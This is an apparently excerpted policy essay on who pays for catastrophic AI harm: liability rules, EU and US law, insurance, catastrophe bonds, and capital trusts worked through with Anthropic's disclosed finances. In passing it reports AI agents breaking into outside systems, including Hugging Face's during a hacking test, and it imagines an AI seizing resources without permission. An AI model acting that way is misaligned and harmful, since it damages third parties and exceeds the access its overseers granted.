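Splitting liability between the developer and the deployers can lead the developer to test and the deployers to check. Suppose each deployer owes the first $1 million of the harm it causes and the developer owes the other $4 million. Testing then saves the developer $10 million a year even if all the deployers check, and checking saves each deployer $2,500 even if the developer tests. This result depends on the developer being able to pay and on insurers rewarding deployers who check, so it supports a capital requirement for the developer as well as insurance for the deployers.

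An AI system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that held only deployers liable would have left nobody to pay for that attack.

### Joint and several liability

Under *joint and several liability*, each party responsible for a harm owes the victim the whole amount, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. Many American states have restricted this rule, so that some or all defendants pay only their own share.

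The difference is very large when one party has little money. Suppose a court finds the single deployer 60% responsible for the $5 billion harm and the developer, which has ample assets, 40% responsible. With joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole $5 billion. If each party owes only its own share, the developer pays $2 billion, the deployer's insurer pays $1 million, and victims don't recover the remaining $2.999 billion.

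Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes making the company that hosts a model and the firm that uses it jointly and severally liable. He would also hold them strictly liable, as American courts do for blasting with dynamite, so that no jury would have to decide what counts as careful AI research. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, while many AI incidents so far have involved data or money.

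Developers can fairly object that a firm with 10% of the blame might have to pay for everything. But otherwise the victims, who have none of the blame, would bear the loss. A developer can also protect itself by choosing its customers and checking their insurance, which victims cannot do.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies strictly liable for injuries from defective software, including AI. It applies to products put on the market on or after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", but a correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December".

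The directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, whether they sell a program or access to it over the internet. A deployer also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. If a developer's defective model is a component of a deployer's product, both are jointly and severally liable. If a victim can't determine how the system works, the court can presume that the product was defective, as long as the victim shows that this is likely.

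Neither a contract nor a national law may limit what these companies owe the injured person, so a liability cap of twelve months' fees has no effect on her claim. The directive has far fewer rules on how companies divide the compensation among themselves. A deployer may waive its right to recover costs from a software supplier that is a small enterprise, but no leading AI developer is that small. The directive otherwise leaves such claims to national law, so a large developer's cap may be enforceable against deployers in one country but not in another.

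The directive also has gaps that matter for a catastrophe.

- It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Companies cannot claim, and neither can people who have lost only money.
- A manufacturer escapes if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. An unprecedented AI failure is the kind of case in which a developer would use it.
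- It does not cover a model that the developer has not yet put on the market or into service.
- It does not require anyone to hold insurance or capital.

If the shared fault injured all the deployers' customers, the victims could hold the developer liable for the full $5 billion, unless the developer had a defence. If the fault instead made AI agents send $5 billion to the wrong accounts, the directive would give the customers no compensation. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses from its own AI agent, and the directive would not prevent this.

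EU countries must write the directive into national law, and many were late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 countries had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Where a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

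The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and one of them wanted it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member answered that the EU's AI Act was already enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act requires companies to take precautions, but it does not provide compensation when those precautions fail.

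Italy has gone further on its own. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by AI there have been able to claim directly from the responsible company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. This helps if the company has gone bankrupt, as long as its policy covers AI.

### American bills

US senators have proposed moving the risk in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Unlike the EU directive, the bill targets the contract between developer and deployer, so it might let a small deployer recover from the developer what it had paid to victims.

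Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. This would give doctors a good reason to check the output, and they can often catch errors that a patient would miss. But if one fault affected thousands of doctors at once, the losses would be left to their individual malpractice policies.

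### Making one party liable for everything

International nuclear conventions make the operator of a power plant exclusively liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, so victims know whom to sue. The Price-Anderson Act gets a similar result, because the reactor owner's policy also covers suppliers. Tran lists this *channelling* of liability among the ideas that AI law might borrow.

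A supplier that cannot be held liable has less reason to make safe parts. After the Fukushima accident, thousands of people sued the companies that had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law made only the operator liable. In 2010, India instead let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign suppliers were then reluctant to build reactors there.

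It is less obvious who the operator is with AI. A developer that hosts its model runs the computers and can switch the model off, but the deployer decides whether to connect it to a bank account or a chemical plant. The developer is usually the better choice of operator for a catastrophe, because one large fund behind it can pay for harm at any of the 1,000 firms. Deployers would then have less reason to be careful. A law could restore some of that incentive by letting the developer recover a fixed sum, such as $1 million, from a careless deployer, and by requiring deployers to insure for that sum.

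### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model so that anyone can download and run it. They may receive nothing from its users and never learn who those users are. Common open-source licences disclaim all liability, but injured third parties have not agreed to these licences, just as they have not agreed to commercial contracts.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company sells a product containing a model released this way, the company is liable for defects in the model and the original developer is not. The exemption may not always apply when a large company gives a model away to attract customers for its other services, because according to the directive's recitals, a free product can still be part of a commercial activity.

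Making the deployer pay is reasonable if it is a solvent company that chose a free model over a paid one with better safeguards. But developers of free models face less pressure to improve safety than they would in a paid market. The 1,000 firms might each be willing to pay $5,000 for a safer model, but they have no contract through which to pay the developer. The developer also cannot withdraw downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

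A capital requirement for open models would therefore have to apply before release. A large technology company could meet it with money from its other business, but a university or small laboratory probably could not. Excluding them would be excessive for models that can do little damage, and for those a regulator could rely on insurance held by the companies that host or sell the models. If someone with no assets could use a model to cause billions of dollars of harm, commercial deployers' insurance would pay nothing. The regulator would have to decide whether to allow the release and, if so, whether to make the developer guarantee payment for harm caused by strangers.

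## Working out a requirement for developers of frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable current AI systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. A regulator that wants these companies to hold money against a catastrophe needs to know what they could already pay. Anthropic, one of these companies, disclosed a good deal about its finances in late 2026 to sell shares to the public.

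### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, the only companies outside banking that had more were Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

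The share sale then nearly doubled that sum. Anthropic offered 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and confirmed two days later that the underwriters had exercised their option to buy another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). Investors also bought $26 billion of shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

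| Anthropic in 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and accessible investments, end of June | 132 |
| New shares sold to the public in November, before fees | 91.6 |
| Shares sold privately in November | 26 |
| **Total** | **about 250** |
| Contractual obligations, November filing | 895.4 |
| Possible further payments with no fixed amount | 150 to 175 |

The total excludes the company's spending and earnings since June. Even so, Anthropic could probably have paid BP's entire bill for Deepwater Horizon more than three times. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mainly for a rise in the value of notes that will convert into shares. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term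 compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic's $895.4 billion of obligations (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, citing the amended filing) is a bigger worry than its losses. Most of it is for computing power over many years. A later filing put computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price*. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, but from 2027 it can cancel a SpaceX computing lease with 90 days' notice. An Amazon contract worth at least $110 billion runs to 2036. Anthropic must pay for contracts it cannot cancel whether or not it uses the computers.

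These commitments matter to accident victims because a supplier whose contract is broken also has a claim in bankruptcy. Suppose a developer fails with $100 billion of assets. It owes victims $100 billion, and suppliers claim $300 billion for broken contracts. If all of them are unsecured creditors, each gets 25 cents on the dollar, so victims receive $25 billion. If $10 billion of the assets had been in a trust for victims alone, they would receive that first and then share the remaining $90 billion with the suppliers, for a total of about $31 billion.

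Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, excluding stock options and similar securities. The fear of losing that much should make its owners more careful than any capital rule would, but, as with the chemical company, it does not guarantee that victims get paid. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct. That duty may make the company more careful than the judgment-proof model predicts, but it does not set aside money to pay victims.

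Other developers are harder to assess. OpenAI had not listed its shares by November, so it had not published a comparable prospectus. Google can support its AI business with its other income, but people harmed by a subsidiary might be unable to claim that income. A regulator would have to ask each developer for the same information: its cash after secured debts, the payments it cannot cancel, its insurance that covers AI, and the companies in its group that victims could sue.

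### Claims that insurers will not cover

Developers already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and murders. AI agents also broke into outside systems in 2026, which makes claims for that kind of damage plausible. Specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. The estimate comes from people who sell AI insurance, and it describes what developers might owe, not what courts have awarded.

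Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells policies that cover errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. A developer would need 200 policies at the maximum limit to cover $10 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

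Ordinary claims can also exceed a developer's insurance cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission.

A small policy can still be useful because insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, so customers and regulators know that somebody with money at risk has examined the system. But an insurer that can lose only $50 million will not spend much investigating how a model might cause $50 billion of harm.

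### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union do not require frontier developers to hold capital, insurance or a bond against a catastrophe. The United Kingdom has no statute specifically for frontier developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the agreement on internal controls that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The California act defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A legislature could use this definition to decide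 which activities need financial backing.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine gives a solvent developer a reason to comply, but the money doesn't go to victims, and a developer bankrupted by a disaster may be unable to pay.

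Neither of the two Senate bills on AI liability, the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act, requires insurance, capital or a bond. In 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems carry liability insurance. It suggested limits of €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for other damage, which are far too low for a catastrophe. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI liability directive that it proposed in 2022 and has since withdrawn.

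David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary agreement. An insurer might in some circumstances deny cover to a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. This would put executives' own money at risk, but it could also make them prefer not to receive such reports, and it would provide no money for victims.

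### Trout's capped liability with compulsory insurance

The most direct proposal copies nuclear law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a statute defining a "critical AI occurrence" as an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or whether critical infrastructure was attacked. The developer alone would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

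Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger. A compulsory premium would charge them for that danger before an accident happened. He also expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do. A single pool can fund safety research and share its inspectors' advice without helping a competing insurer. He points to the institute that American reactor owners set up after Three Mile Island. It once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking warnings he had ignored to the board and the nuclear regulator.

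Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless, even though they would pay nothing for harm above it. He reasons that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would raise the amount at stake. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care.

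The reply is sound for a firm with few assets but weaker for Anthropic after its share sale. If a developer has $250 billion that victims could collect, a $200 billion cap reduces the most it can lose. The proposal also depends on insurance that nobody sells. At Munich Re's limit per policy, a developer would need 4,000 policies to reach $200 billion.

Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, narrowed the idea a year later in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He accepts that insurers sometimes fail to reduce harm, for example when they cut prices to win customers or reward firms for superficial compliance. He argues that a mandate would work best if it covered only catastrophes and led a few large developers to form one specialised insurer, preferably a *mutual*, which its customers own. He would not let a developer use a *captive*, an insurer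 owned by the firm it covers. That restriction is essential, because a captive with no outside money relies on the developer's own funds to pay claims.

### A government indemnity paid for by each training run

Trout's other scheme, government cover for disasters too large for private insurers, would charge a developer each time it trained a model above a certain size. The fee would rise with *effective compute*, the amount of calculation adjusted for improvements in the software. Nuclear operators used to pay the American government an indemnity fee based on a plant's maximum power output. Trout objects that this fee gave them no reason to be careful once they had chosen the plant's size.

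A fee based on computing power could have the same fault. Two developers might train equally large models, one with strong safeguards and one with almost none, and pay the same. Trout would use his expert survey to calculate each developer's fee individually. Developers would also learn from the survey's questions which risks they had to reduce. Individual fees are better than a flat fee, but the experts would need to know what safeguards each developer uses.

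Part of the money would go back into safety research through *quadratic financing*, which rewards projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to pay for. Trout accepts that the formula needs defences against collusion, because two firms could raise their subsidies by agreeing to back each other's projects.

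### Making rivals pay the excess

The law could also require developers to insure one another. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the firm that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on a risk score calculated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

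Suppose four other firms have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the excess is $10 billion. The first pays $4 billion. If it had halved its score to 20, the total would have been 80 and it would have paid $2.5 billion. But the inputs Friedman suggests measure the scale of a business more than how careful it is. A firm could lower its score by shrinking, and would get no credit for better safeguards unless the formula included them.

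More importantly, a developer that may have to pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to inspect that rival and share tools that make its models safer. US states use a similar arrangement to protect customers of failed insurers.

Firms might take more risks if they expected others to pay. Friedman's main reply is that the others would owe nothing until the responsible firm had run out of money. He is not sure that this threshold is right for AI, because a failing developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or might have to sell its technology to somebody less careful. He would consider an earlier payment if it were a loan to the responsible firm.

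The threshold keeps a solvent firm from passing on its losses, but it gives a firm that expects to go bankrupt no reason to limit losses beyond that point. The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The firms that have to pay will also be selling AI, so the disaster may cut their revenue just when payment is due, which is the same wrong-way risk as in the nuclear industry's shared layer.

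### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the AI industry could provide the money instead. Insurers already sell *catastrophe bonds* to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI.

1. A separate company sells the bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return for taking the risk.
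3. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the losses. If none happens before the bonds mature, the investors get it back.

The developer's payment would rise or fall with an independent score for its safety practices. Without that link, the bonds would create moral hazard.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional four to six times that because nobody can price the risk well. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers spent $10 million each, they could buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if the law made bonds compulsory.

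Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so bonds covering one would lose money when investors' AI shares were also falling. AI Frontiers replies that investors could also bet against technology shares. Some hedge funds could, but they would want the developer to pay a higher return to cover the cost of the bet.

The contract also has to define what counts as a disaster. A court award of damages is an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release money sooner but might not hurt anyone. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after the measurable event and paying it out after a court decision. Once investors have handed over the money, victims do not depend on the developer's solvency,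 so this is a safer source of payment than a rival's promise. The amounts are much too small for now.

### A plain capital minimum

The simplest rule would make each developer keep a set amount in safe assets. Nobody would have to price the risk, find an insurer or decide how dangerous a rival is. The usual objection is that the rule ties up money without specifying any precautions. It also won't make a developer more careful if that developer already has far more than the minimum at stake.

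The rule affects rich and poor developers differently. It keeps a rich developer's money available for victims when it might otherwise go to suppliers, lenders or later spending. A poor developer must either put new money at risk or stay out of the most dangerous work. Since capital need not be cash, the law would have to require separate assets that only victims could claim.

### A $10 billion requirement, worked through

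Suppose five developers must each put $10 billion of Treasury bills in a trust before they train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe. Victims of a catastrophe draw first on the trust of the developer responsible. If that trust and the developer's other assets run out, victims draw equally on the other four trusts. Each developer must refill its trust afterwards, and none may pay dividends or buy back shares until it has.

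The amount is the 99.9% value at risk in the earlier Pareto example, which assumes a 1% yearly chance of an event and a tail exponent of 1. Nobody knows whether those figures describe an AI developer, so they only illustrate how the requirement behaves.

If money costs a developer five percentage points more than Treasury bills earn, each trust costs $500 million a year and all five cost $2.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so one trust would cost it about 0.6% of revenue. The real cost is probably lower while the company holds so much cash anyway. Having $10 billion more in safe assets also makes a company a safer investment, so its shareholders should accept a slightly lower return, as Admati and Hellwig argue about banks.

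Buying the same cover with catastrophe bonds would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year at AI Frontiers' prices, if that much cover were available. The bonds would also pay for the disaster, so a fair comparison adds the expected loss to the trust's cost. If the expected loss is 2%, this adds $200 million a year and brings the trust to about $700 million, which is still cheaper than the bonds.

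The table uses three losses from the Pareto example. The last column assumes that victims can also collect $100 billion from the responsible developer's other assets.

| Loss | From the responsible developer's trust | From the other four trusts | Unpaid | Unpaid if the developer has another $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | $10 billion | $17 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
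| $720 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $670 billion | $570 billion |

If the responsible developer has no money beyond its trust, each of the others pays $4.25 billion toward the smallest loss. The five trusts together pay only 7% of the damages from the largest. The law could also make every developer promise to pay another $10 billion after a disaster, which would cost little in advance. But if the responsible developer were bankrupt and one of the others could not raise the money, the promises would bring in $30 billion instead of $50 billion.

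The trust's yearly cost is high compared with the expected harm. In the Pareto example, expected harm was only $79 million a year with an exponent of 1 and $241 million with an exponent of 0.7, so a trust that costs society $500 million a year would not be worth it even if it prevented every accident. The case for the trust is stronger if the danger is greater or the capital is cheaper. With a 5% yearly chance of an event and an exponent of 0.7, expected harm is about $1.2 billion a year. The trust would have to prevent about 40% of that harm to be worth its $500 million cost, or about 8% if the true cost to society were $100 million.

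How much harm the requirement would prevent depends on what each developer already has at stake. If doubling the spending on care halves the chance of a disaster, as in the earlier illustrations, a developer with nothing to lose but the money in its trust would spend about 32% of what it should to prevent a $100 billion loss, and about 12% for a $720 billion loss. A developer with another $250 billion at stake would behave much the same with or without the trust. The requirement would most change the behaviour of developers that can build a dangerous model but have few assets.

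### New entrants and developers abroad

The requirement would keep some newcomers out. A start-up with $1 billion of revenue would spend half of that revenue on a $10 billion trust, if it could raise the money at all. Established developers might welcome having fewer competitors. Trout cites research suggesting that the industry will end up with very few firms anyway, which is a poor reason to speed up that consolidation.

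A regulator could reduce the damage by making the amount depend on what a model can do. A small firm would need no trust if its model were harmless, but it would need the full amount if the model could help someone attack a power grid, because the victims' losses would not depend on the firm's size. A small firm that needed the full amount could also buy cover from the developers' mutual, if an independent body set the entry conditions so that members could not exclude competitors.

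Developers might move abroad to escape a national rule. A government can prevent much of this by applying the rule to anyone who sells access to a model in its market, as coastal countries require insurance from foreign tankers that enter their ports. A developer would then have to give up its American or European customers to avoid the trust. The trust should be held in the country that imposes the rule.

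That approach does not cover a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, or one whose system causes harm before it has any customers. Governments would have to agree on a common minimum to cover these developers, and the Basel rules show that countries adopt such minimums slowly when each is watching its competitors. A country could still start on its own by requiring a modest amount, because $500 million a year is small compared with what the largest developers earn from their customers.

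### Racing and expected rescue

Competition can make developers careless even if they have money at stake. Friedman argues that being first could bring customers, investment and political influence, so a firm that slows down for safety risks losing all three to a rival that does not.

Suppose a developer can gain $300 million by releasing a model a month early, without its last safety tests. Skipping them adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is $1 billion of expected harm. If the developer can lose only its $10 billion trust, its expected loss is $100 million, so it skips the tests. With shared liability, the other four trusts have a combined expected loss of $400 million, so the industry as a whole would be better off if the developer finished the tests.

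The rivals may not be able to stop it. Each has only $100 million of expected loss, and would have to know that the developer had skipped the tests. They might agree on common testing standards, but competitors that agree to delay products may be breaking competition law. Friedman would add an exemption for genuine safety agreements. A regulator would need to supervise that exemption, since developers could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high.

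A fixed capital minimum does little to slow a race, because a developer pays the same for its trust whether it trains one model a year or five. Trout's fee for each training run would raise the cost of every run, but it would have to be large to affect companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

Governments can also weaken the incentive by rescuing a developer. As Trout points out, no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or leave victims of a major disaster without help. Some industry officials have already asked the American government to back their liabilities. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars to large suppliers would have powerful allies in asking for help, because those suppliers would lose money if it failed.

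The form of a government rescue matters more than its size. Suppose a developer could pay only $50 billion of a $100 billion loss. If the government paid the other $50 billion directly to victims, the developer would lose just as much as it would without a rescue. If the government gave the developer $50 billion to stay in business, the shareholders would keep a company they should have lost. A law could therefore allow emergency payments only to victims and give the government a claim against the developer for the money.

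The government could also charge for this protection in advance. Under the assumptions of the Pareto example, a fair fee for covering losses between $50 billion and $1 trillion would be $30 million a year per developer if the exponent is 1, and $157 million if it is 0.7. Either fee is affordable, but nobody can tell which is right, and a fee that is too low would subsidise the developers most likely to cause a disaster.

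### Harms after which nobody could be paid

No fund could cover some possible disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer's model helped somebody cause another pandemic as costly, the five trusts would pay about 0.3% of the cost. Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no court to order payment. Friedman also cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median answer put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%. This measures opinion about something nobody has observed, but it explains why several of these proposals try to charge developers before the harm occurs.

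Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested that courts award punitive damages for an accident that revealed a risk of a much larger, uninsurable one. If a model caused $10 million of harm, and the court found that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, it would add $100 million to the award. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the minor failures that might otherwise warn of the catastrophe.

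Trout doubts that American courts could do this without a major change in the law, and the Constitution's limits on punitive damages might forbid it. Juries would also have to estimate the larger risk, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer. More fundamentally, a dangerous system might cause no small accidents before a catastrophe.

Trout's own training fee would not depend on an accident occurring. If experts thought a training run had a one in a million chance of causing $16 trillion of harm, the fee for that risk would be $16 million. At one in 10,000, it would be $1.6 billion. Trout accepts that the government would be as unable as the developer to pay for extinction, so for that risk the fee would not insure anyone. It would work as a tax on dangerous training, and its value would depend on whether developers changed what they built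 to pay less.

A tax also lets a developer go ahead if it is willing to pay. When experts' estimates of the chance of an irreversible disaster differ by a factor of 100, a regulator has better reason to require specific safeguards, and to refuse permission for a training run until the developer can show that the safeguards work.
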